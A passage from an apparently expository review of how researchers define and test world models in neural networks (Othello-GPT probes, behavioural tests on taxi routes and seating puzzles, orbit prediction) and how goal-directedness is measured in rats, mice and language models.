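Later work looked at how Othello-GPT computes the board and the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that follows a rule about four squares. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron makes the network more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A person would instead apply one rule about trapped discs everywhere on the board.

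Singh and colleagues looked for such neurons automatically by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron in the network. Each tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The team then switched off the neurons that respond when a move is legal along one particular line. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions, compared with 0.8% of positions where the move was legal along a different line. So the neurons do roughly what the trees describe, but other mechanisms must also contribute, since the move's probability usually didn't fall that far.

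Under the definition, this doesn't show that Othello-GPT has only a large collection of tricks instead of a world model, because the definition doesn't restrict how *f*₁ gets from the moves to the board. A network that uses thousands of local rules can represent the board just as accurately as one that uses a single general rule. However, Li and colleagues say that if a network meets the definition only approximately, its world model may explain only part of its behaviour, with miscellaneous rules of thumb explaining the rest.

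Still, the objection has some merit. A chess program applies the same rule for bishops on every diagonal, and someone who takes such a program as a paradigm case may reasonably find Othello-GPT, with its local rules, a poor match. The difference would matter if the network faced a situation those rules don't cover. Anyone who cares mainly about unfamiliar situations needs to know how the network computes the board as well as whether it does.

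### Leaving out the effects of actions

Reinforcement-learning researchers are mainly concerned with the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. On Andreas's scale, Li and colleagues' definition describes a map rather than a simulator.

Othello-GPT does represent some effects of actions. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had turned over. When they removed this information for one disc, the network mostly predicted moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. Measured against the moves that would then be legal, it made 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 when the information was left in. But the latest move had already happened. A player who is planning needs to know what several possible moves would do, and the experiment didn't test whether the network represents that.

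Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied whether the network's activations reflect the rules of the game as well as the board. Linear probes accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones, and also distinguished different kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square. The total probability that the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game but stayed at around 7% or less. (The 0.01% error rate counts only its first choice.)

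The team also tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activations shifted between consecutive moves. This worked better than chance, but not very well. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% with the best of several ways of re-encoding the activations. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses any of this information. A reinforcement-learning researcher could accept all these results and still say Othello-GPT has no world model, because nobody has shown that it can compare the outcomes of different moves.

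### A rival definition: recovering the hidden variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, begin with the process that generates the data. A photograph of a room depends on hidden variables such as the positions of the objects and the direction of the light. If *z* stands for these variables and ψ for the process that turns them into data, the data are *x* = ψ(*z*). A network's representation, Φ, learns the world model if

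Φ(*x*) = *T*(*z*)

where *T* is some simple transformation. The network may list the variables in a different order or reverse their signs, for example, but it mustn't scramble them. *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* sums up the idea by calling a world model an "inverse" of observations.

Both definitions need a restriction to simple functions, for the same reason. Under Li and colleagues' definition, *M* can be any simple aspect of the world, so one neuron that tracks sentiment is enough. Zhang and colleagues' definition requires much more, since the network must recover *all* the hidden variables. A review also depends on the product and on how the reviewer writes, so the sentiment neuron alone would not be enough. However, their definition doesn't require the network to use what it represents.

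Othello doesn't fit their definition neatly, although they cite its board as an example of a world model. They assume that the hidden variables fully determine the data. Different sequences of moves can produce the same Othello board, so the board doesn't determine the list of moves that the network reads. Strictly, the hidden variables would also have to include the order of the moves, which the standard probes don't test for.

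Many different sets of hidden variables can explain the same data equally well, so the data alone can't determine which set is the true one. This well-known obstacle to recovering hidden variables is called non-identifiability. Zhang and colleagues get around it by assuming that networks tend to learn simple solutions, an assumption that experiments broadly support.

To measure simplicity, they treat every variable as either 1 or −1 and write each function as a sum of products. The function's "degree" is the largest number of variables that it multiplies together. For example, the larger of two variables is

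max(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ½ + ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ − ½*x*₁*x*₂

which has degree 2. They then assume that a network finds the solution with the lowest total degree, and prove four things:

- With a single task, it is never simpler to recover the hidden variables first than to solve the task directly.
- With many tasks, a shared representation can be simpler overall, if it makes enough of them easier.
- If every possible task is equally common, all representations that preserve the information are equally simple on average, so the network has no reason to settle on the true variables.
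- If tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are even slightly more common, the simplest solution recovers those variables exactly, apart from their order and signs.

The third result makes sense because any representation helps with some tasks and hinders others. Knowing what objects a photograph shows makes it easier to describe the scene but doesn't help much with predicting the brightness of one pixel. The fourth result could explain why language models might learn world models. Predicting text involves many tasks at once, and people mostly write about objects and events, not pixels.

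The proof depends on idealised conditions: the number of tasks must approach infinity, the network must always find the simplest solution, and some tasks must have a single hidden variable as their answer. Zhang and colleagues also show that an unsuitable network design can prevent the hidden variables from being recovered. We can therefore use the theorem to predict when a network should have a world model, but not to establish whether a particular language model has one. For that, we would need a list of the true hidden variables behind ordinary text, and nobody has one. Li and colleagues' definition is easier to apply because researchers can pick one aspect of the world and look for it.

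### Did the criteria come from paradigm cases?

Li and colleagues largely worked from examples to reach their definition. They say they want one that fits the spirit of existing usage, that experiments can test, and that isn't trivial. They first survey what people have called models, from Craik's "small-scale model" to the board in Othello-GPT, and look for common themes. They then propose a definition and add conditions to exclude cases it shouldn't admit. They add "learned" to exclude word co-occurrence, "emergent" to exclude the network trained to report sentiment, and "causal" to exclude the unused half of the activations. They use these cases as Schwitzgebel uses his negative examples. Li and colleagues had to judge that word co-occurrence is a trivial case before they could write the test, since no test in the battery shows this.

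Others may judge the cases differently. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes the arrangements of words that come from simple co-occurrence as the most map-like of the world models claimed to exist in language models. This conflicts less with Li and colleagues' view than it seems to, because they don't deny that co-occurrence data contain a rough model of the world, only that a network which receives the data has learned it. Their conditions are partly labels to report separately, like the optional features on Rosenbloom's map.

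The definition gives some strange results for the examples people use to explain "world model". A thermostat meets the basic requirement, because the state of its switch shows whether the room is below 18 °C. Its model is neither learned nor emergent, since the temperature is already in its input and the decision to heat the room reveals the model. The dynamics model in Ha and Schmidhuber's system, a paradigm case for many researchers, may also fail to be emergent, because they trained it to output the next state. Li and colleagues' conditions pick out structure that nobody trained the network to produce, which is what surprises people who study language models, but an engineer who builds a world model on purpose has no reason to care whether it is emergent.

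Othello-GPT was a paradigm case for the three authors in particular, because all of them had worked on the original study. The network's success under their definition therefore does little to show that the definition is good. Garg's test tells us more about the network, because its result could have been negative, and for the linear black-and-white probe it was.

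## What do behavioural tests for world models add, and do they agree with the internal ones?

Researchers can apply Li and colleagues' definition only to a network whose activations they can read. A behavioural test needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works on models whose developers keep the internals private. The simplest such test checks how often a network's next move is legal, and Othello-GPT passes it easily. But a network can pass while barely tracking the state of its world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explained why and proposed stricter tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

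### Same state, same future

Their tests are for worlds that are finite-state machines, which have a finite number of states and fixed rules for which moves are possible in each state and where they lead. For example, a robot in a corridor of five rooms, numbered 1 to 5, starts in room 1 and moves one room left (L) or right (R) at a time. It can't go left from room 1 or right from room 5.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, implies that in a machine with no duplicate states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. For example, the histories RR and RRRL both end in room 3, where the robot can do LL but not RRR. The history R ends in room 2, where the robot can do RRR but not LL.

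Checking one move at a time can't distinguish room 2 from room 3, because both L and R are legal in each. On a long random walk the robot spends only a quarter of its time in the end rooms, so a network that chose L or R by tossing a coin would make a legal choice 87.5% of the time. In a corridor of 100 rooms, the figure would be 99.5%. Vafa and colleagues make the same point with a 1,000-row version of Connect Four, where dropping discs at random is legal in more than 99% of positions.

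They therefore test longer continuations, in two ways:

- *Compression*: after two histories that lead to the same state, does the network allow the same continuations? A network that allows LL after RR but not after RRRL fails.
- *Distinction*: after two histories that lead to different states, does the network allow different continuations? Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network gets right. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct.

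The coin-tossing network treats all histories alike, so it would score perfectly on compression and zero on distinction recall. Real networks give every move at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if its probability is above 1%.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned records of New York taxi rides into directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. They trained one network on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes under various simulated traffic conditions, and one on random routes. All three gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips. The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

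| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest in traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

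The older tests, next-turn legality and a linear probe for the current intersection, suggest that all three networks have a good map, but the new ones suggest that two of them don't. The researchers drew the map implied by the routes of the best network, which was trained on random routes, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. They also drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so a few random mistakes can't explain the errors in the network's map.

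To create detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The paper reports overriding 1% of turns, although Quanta Magazine described this as blocking 1% of the streets. Shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns, so about a third of trips would have included a detour. Since 31% of all trips failed, most trips with a detour probably failed.

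The network trained on random routes handled detours well even though it failed the compression test half the time. The distinction test seems to predict this kind of robustness better than the compression test does, though it's hard to be sure with only three networks.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, repeated the experiment on the shortest routes and got almost the same results: 93% for the probe, 11% for compression, and 69% valid routes with 1% detours. They then trained networks to predict several turns ahead and to keep their predicted activations close to the ones that followed. In the best version, histories that led to the same intersection, with the same destination, produced much more similar activations (0.85, up from 0.69, where 1 means they point in the same direction). But compression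 rose only to 14%, and valid routes with detours to 73%, so making the inside of the network more map-like did little for its behaviour.

### Othello and seating puzzles

The two versions of Othello-GPT scored very differently on the same tests. The one trained on random games scored 98% for compression, 99% for distinction precision and 100% for distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0%, 65% and 27%. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the version trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, and the other completed 5%.

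They also gave language models puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that fit the clues so far, so two lists of clues that leave the same arrangements open should allow the same further clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues, but its compression score was 21%. Qwen 1.5 (110B) had the best score, 53%. (According to the paper's text, no model exceeded 40%, but this contradicts the paper's own figure.) All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

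A low compression score can make a model look worse than it is, because a single disagreement fails the whole comparison. In the puzzles, the researchers tried five further clues after each pair of lists. Suppose a model judges each clue correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. It gives matching answers about one clue 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but about all five only 37% of the time. On the same assumption of independence, a model that was right about 84% of the time would score 21%, as GPT-4 did. An accuracy of 84% is poor for such easy puzzles, but the score doesn't mean GPT-4 lost track of the seating in four cases out of five.

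Networks trained on human games may also score poorly because they predict human moves well. Two championship games can reach the same board by different routes, and the earlier moves may reveal how strong the players are, so a good predictor of human moves could reasonably predict different continuations. Such a network is also unlikely to give a legal but terrible move more than a 1% chance, which lowers its distinction recall. Neither point explains the failures on detours, where the network only had to keep making legal moves.

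Results are similar in chess. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess networks with sequences of moves chosen to expose their mistakes about the rules. None of them was fully reliable, though some choices of data and training helped.

### A test of how a network learns

A network's behaviour on a new task may reveal more than its behaviour on the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed an "inductive bias probe" based on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data leave several open. Researchers fine-tune the network (train it further on a small set of examples) and look at how it generalises. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read activations.

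In the corridor, for instance, they could give each room a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a network on 100 histories, each marked with its final room's label. If how the network learns depends on the rooms, it should give the same label to any other history that ends in the same room. Vafa and colleagues ran this test on corridors like the one above, using many random labellings. They scored how well each network treated histories ending in the same room alike and how well it told different rooms apart, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative.

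With five rooms, a transformer (the design behind today's language models) scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top choice of move was always legal. On Othello, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no such training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training had apparently not given the first model any tendency to generalise by board position. The trained model was worst at telling apart boards that allow the same next moves, so Vafa and colleagues suggest that it tracks only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal.

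Part of this failure may come from the test. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to give similar boards similar labels, which lowers its score for telling states apart because the labels were random. The same paper reports that training on Othello helped a great deal with more natural questions about the board. The trained transformer learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one. It is harder to attribute the low score for respecting sameness to the test.

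### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The best-known result in the 2025 paper concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' next positions were almost perfect. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force for the planets in our solar system, giving it the true value at 1% of the points. Its other predictions were poor.

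They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

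A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions with ten values of the force and had to fill in the rest, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in these models' training data, so the results are better evidence about whether they recognised where it applied than about whether they had learned it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released much stronger models since.

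Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of speed and distance.

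Fine-tuning can also mislead by overstating what a network had already learned. In simulations of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted badly and a linear probe found almost nothing. Fine-tuning still raised the correlation with the star's energy to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network something new.

Internò and colleagues partly blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That could explain the result on our solar system, which has only one star, but not the result on thousands of systems, where the masses varied. Their probe also has an average error of about 25%, and finding the force inside the network doesn't show that the network uses it to predict orbits. The two teams can both be right, since the network contained a fair approximation of the force but didn't build on it when learning a task that depended on the force.

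Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed and explain why. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. Nothing in the input showed that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places, and the network never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead and varied how much of the past each received.

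A network that saw only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly, with a linear probe explaining 99.9% of its variation. One that saw 100 positions represented the force less well (about 90%) but the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (99.8%). This second network had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits instead of Newton's explanation of them. It also predicted orbits better than the first, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

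A failed test may therefore mean only that a network lacks the world model the researchers had in mind. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the ellipse is a simplified description of the world, so the Keplerian network has a world model, though not one that would help with a question about forces.

### The verdicts side by side

The table below combines these results with the probe results for Othello-GPT from the earlier studies.

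| System | Can a probe read the state? | Does it treat histories that reach the same state alike? | Does it cope with detours or a new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi network, shortest routes | Yes (91%) | No (10%) | No (8% of routes valid with 10% detours) |
| Taxi network, random routes | Yes (99%) | Half the time (50%) | Yes (100% with 10% detours) |
| Othello-GPT, championship games | Mostly (91%, with a nonlinear probe) | No (0%) | No (5% of games legal with 10% detours) |
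| Othello-GPT, random games | Yes (over 99%) | Yes (98%) | Detours: yes (97%). Random labels: a similar network did badly |
| Orbit network | Roughly (correlation of 0.91 with the force) | The test doesn't apply | No (correlation of 0.05 after fine-tuning) |

The taxi network trained on shortest routes is the clearest case of passing an internal test and failing the behavioural ones. These results are compatible because the probe shows that the activations contain the location, while compression requires the output to depend on nothing else about the past. In Li and colleagues' terms, compression tests something close to causal completeness. However, nobody intervened on the taxi networks' activations, so these networks have met only the basic requirement of Li and colleagues' definition. Othello-GPT has also passed the intervention tests, and the version trained on random games does well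 on compression and detours too.

The behavioural tests can also disagree with one another. The imaginary lookup table for Othello would score 100% for compression and distinction, and no detour could disrupt it. But it would fail the inductive bias probe. Each history has its own row, so learning labels for 100 rows would not help the table label the others.

If these tests measured a single property, they should agree better than they do. It seems more useful to treat them as measuring different things: whether a network contains the state, whether it relies on the state alone, and whether it can use the state in new ways.

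### Which paradigm does Othello-GPT resemble?

The paradigm method can also give conflicting verdicts. The table below, which is only an illustration, compares two paradigm cases (a learned simulator like Ha and Schmidhuber's and the map formed by the location cells in a rat's brain) with Othello-GPT trained on random games and the imaginary Othello table. "Rat's map" means only those cells, not everything the rat may do with them.

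| Feature | Learned simulator | Rat's map | Othello-GPT | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a suitable probe could read the current state from it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Histories that reach the same state look roughly alike inside it | yes | yes | yes | no |
| It uses direct observations of the environment | yes | yes | no | no |
| It arose without anyone designing or training it to represent states | no | yes | yes | no |
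| It predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to | yes | no | no | no |
| It predicts reward | yes | no | no | no |

Tversky's ratio model turns these entries into scores between 0 and 1. With equal weights for all features, and the same values of *α* and *β* as in the falcon example (0.5 and 0.25), the results are:

| | Similarity to the learned simulator | Similarity to the rat's map |
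|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Lookup table | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With any cut-off between 0.62 and 0.92, such as 0.7, Othello-GPT counts as having a world model if the paradigm is the rat's map, but not if it is the simulator. The lookup table doesn't count under either paradigm. Both comparisons use the same list of facts about Othello-GPT, so the difference in its results comes from the choice of paradigm.

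Some entries are debatable. For example, someone could append a possible move to the game so far, run Othello-GPT and read the resulting board with a probe. The network would then be predicting the effect of an action, although only because a person had set it up to do so. Changing that entry to "yes" would raise Othello-GPT's similarity to the simulator to 0.75, just above the cut-off.

A simulator isn't guaranteed to represent every quantity in its world either. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) trained simulators modelled on DreamerV3, a well-known reinforcement-learning system, in a world with four hidden quantities. A probe recovered 10% of the variation in these quantities when training included predicting a single number based on them, and 77% when it included predicting all four. Vakalis adds that a simulator can contain a quantity and still update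 it wrongly, so even engineers who deliberately build a world model need to test the result.

### Would a world model amount to understanding?

People care about these verdicts partly because they take a world model as a sign of understanding. The AI researcher Andrew Ng called the work on Othello-GPT a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, and said that they understand the world to some extent. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that having a world model isn't enough for understanding, though they don't claim that AI can't understand things.

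They define world models as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. Their definition is more demanding than Li and colleagues', which doesn't require the rules. If a world model in the stronger sense isn't enough for understanding, one in the weaker sense isn't either.

Their first example, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall, arranged to test whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641, and one particular domino never falls. With a model that tracks every domino, the only available explanation is that no neighbouring domino fell either. A person who understands the machine can explain that the domino falls only if the number has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and 641 is prime.

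The other examples have the same form. A reader can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order or which one contains the main idea. Mathematicians report this experience with Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. Someone can also picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits in Niels Bohr's atom without knowing that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies.

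One reply is that the states were too low-level, and that a richer world model could include "641 is prime" as a state and link it to the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a state can contain anything, including the reasons for a theory, no failure of understanding could count against the claim that understanding consists in having a world model.

That objection is fair against the general claim, but not against particular ones. Researchers can decide in advance that the state is "the number is prime", look for it in a network's activations, change it and see whether the network's predictions about the dominoes change. They could easily find nothing. Liu and colleagues did part of this with orbits. They looked for force and the shape of the ellipse as rival candidates for the state, and the ellipse was clearer in the networks given more of the past. But they didn't test whether changing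 either one changed the predictions.

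## Can behaviour alone show that a system is goal-directed?

A hungry rat presses a lever, gets a food pellet and presses again. Psychologists call this pressing goal-directed if the rat presses because it wants a pellet and expects to get one. They call it a habit if the sight of the lever triggers the movement because food has often followed pressing. As long as the rat stays hungry and the lever keeps delivering pellets, the two look the same.

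### Is the rat pressing for food or out of habit?

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits by changing something that should matter only to an animal with a goal. In an outcome devaluation test, they make the outcome less attractive, for instance by letting a rat eat its fill of the food it gets for pressing a lever. In a contingency degradation test, they give the rat food even when it hasn't pressed the lever, so that pressing makes less difference. A goal-directed action becomes less frequent in either test, while a habit continues. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines goal-directed behaviour by these two effects.

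*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes an experiment in which rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever while a 30-second tone played. Some rats could earn at least one pellet during every tone, and others during only half of the tones, but both groups earned the same number of pellets overall. The researchers then put some rats from each group off the pellets by making them ill with an injection after they had eaten some. The remaining rats got the same pellets and injections on separate days, so they had been just as ill but had no reason to dislike the pellets.

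Finally, the rats heard the tone and could press the lever, but no pellets came. If the lever had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, and even a habit might have weakened.

Among the rats that had earned pellets during half of the tones, those with the aversion pressed less than the others. Their pressing was goal-directed, since they must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. Among the rats that had earned pellets during every tone, those with the aversion pressed as much as the others, even though, according to Bouton, such a rat would refuse to eat the pellets. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable, and that this lets a habit form.

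The devaluation test is also a test for a simple world model in the reinforcement-learning sense. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a theory in which goal-directed control relies on a model of the outcomes of actions and habitual control does not.

The two tests don't always give the same result. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* cites studies in which rats with damage to particular brain areas ignored a change in contingency but still responded to devaluation. So whether a rat counts as goal-directed can depend on whether it must pass both tests or only one. The result also applies to an act in a particular setting, not to the whole animal. Bouton reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual act goal-directed again.

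### When a hungry bird fails the test

An animal heading for food is a paradigm case of goal-directedness, but some animals that seem to do this fail the tests. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. A bird that pecked to get food should have learned to stop. The pigeon did stop after a while, but when the food returned, it started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

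Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that explaining an animal's act by its beliefs and desires requires experimental evidence that the animal wants the outcome and believes the act will produce it. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that chicks which kept approaching a food bowl under a similar rule still got food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. The pigeon's behaviour is a good answer to this objection. It started pecking again because it had received food for *not* pecking, which makes no sense if it pecked to get food.

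Heyes and Dickinson add that evolution makes even unthinking behaviour look rational in an animal's normal environment, so researchers have to test such behaviour where the usual rules don't hold. Their point explains why the pigeon's pecking looked goal-directed when it wasn't, and that explanation is a good reason to let the test overrule a paradigm case.

A failed test can also mislead. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that had learned to work for sugar water while hungry. An experimenter might expect the rats to value it differently once they were thirsty instead, find no change in their behaviour, and conclude that they were acting out of habit. But rats do adjust if they have previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Without that experience, they apparently don't know what it is worth to them when they are thirsty.

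### Trying the tests on language models

When Arghal and colleagues removed the locked door from their grid, in what amounts to a contingency test, the model fetched the key much less often. By the rat psychologists' standard, fetching the key had been mostly goal-directed. In another grid, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A model indifferent to the key would presumably have done so in about half. However, rotating or reflecting the grid didn't significantly change performance, so the model wasn't just repeating a fixed pattern of moves.

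Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a language model, unlike a rat, may have read many descriptions of the behaviour it shows in an experiment. They examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced similar states in them, and none had ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. By the same reasoning, a model that reads "the pellets now make you ill" may stop pressing because that is how such stories usually continue. A better devaluation test would let the model discover through its own actions that the outcome had lost its value, without any text describing the change.

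### Scoring a mouse at a fork

The rat tests assess whether an act is goal-directed, one act at a time. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), that applies to any system whose choices and their effects we can model.

Suppose a mouse stands where two corridors meet. Cheese is equally likely to be at the end of either corridor, the mouse can tell which, and it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. MEG measures how much better we can predict the mouse's choices if we assume that it wants the cheese than if we assume that it chooses at random.

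We first need to know what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. If we assumed that it never makes mistakes, a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence. They give each outcome a utility *U*, here 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The predicted probability that the mouse chooses option *d* in situation *s* is then

*P*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β*·*U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*β*·*U*(*d*′, *s*))

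where the sum covers all the options *d*′. If *β* is zero, the mouse chooses at random, and the higher *β* is, the more reliably it picks the better option. Of all the ways to reach a given average utility, this one is the most random (it has "maximum entropy"), so it assumes as little as possible about how the mouse chooses. The score is

MEG = maxᵦ E[Σ (ln *P*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*))]

where *n* is the number of options, the sum covers all the mouse's decisions, and E is the average over what the mouse actually does.

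The best-fitting prediction is that our mouse will go to the cheese 80% of the time. This requires exp(2*β*) = 4, so *β* is about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The table gives the scores of some other mice.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best *β* | MEG |
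|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |

The mouse in the last row avoids the cheese and scores as high as the mouse that goes to it 80% of the time. The positive score makes some sense, because a mouse that usually picks the wrong corridor must be able to tell where the cheese is. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about two-choice memory tests. Schulz and Scheuber explain that it is hard to score far below chance without knowing the right answers. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead give a negative score to a mouse that avoids the cheese.

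MEG measures the strength of the evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese, not the strength of its desire for it. A mouse that chose correctly 80% of the time at ten such forks would score 1.9, nearly three times the score of a mouse that always chose correctly at one fork. So we can't use raw scores to compare systems that face tasks of different sizes.

### The same score for a goal and a habit

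MEG depends only on the choices a system makes in the conditions where we observe it. Suppose one mouse goes to the cheese because it wants to eat it, while another turns towards the smell out of habit. If both always reach the cheese, they both get a MEG score of 0.69.

Suppose the cheese is bad on half of the trials, and the mice can tell when it is. The first mouse avoids the bad cheese, and the second doesn't. For the goal of getting good cheese and avoiding bad cheese, the first still scores 0.69, while the second scores 0 because it is right only half the time. A devaluation test separates mice that MEG could not distinguish before.

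However, the second mouse still gets a perfect score for the goal of reaching *any* cheese, so it may want cheese rather than be acting out of habit. A psychologist could offer the mouse the bad cheese directly and see whether it takes it. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that different goals can fit the same observed behaviour, and suggest that changing a system's conditions might distinguish its true goals from the others.

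MEG can also give a means the same score as an end. If a mouse's choices affect whether it gets the cheese only by determining which room it enters, the mouse scores at least as high for entering a particular room as for getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues consider this useful because an agent with a goal for next week must also appear directed at some state of the world tomorrow. Researchers can therefore find evidence of long-term goals without observing the agent for that long, although they can't tell from the score alone what the agent ultimately wants.

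### Did the model do its best?

MEG can't tell a lack of ability from a lack of interest. Arghal and colleagues' model, for example, chose the best move less often in larger and more cluttered grids, but it may have been trying just as hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

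GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

where each result is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means that a model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. With five blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average. Suppose one model can measure blocks well enough to average 17 cm but only manages 16.5. It gains 1.5 cm over a random pair out of a possible 2, so it scores 0.75. A second model measures so badly that it could average only 16 cm, and does. It scores 1, although its towers are lower.

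Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks, and estimated what each model's abilities would allow by testing those abilities separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower, using inaccurate height readings | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
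| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers despite distractions and actions that sometimes go wrong | The same three, plus building |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

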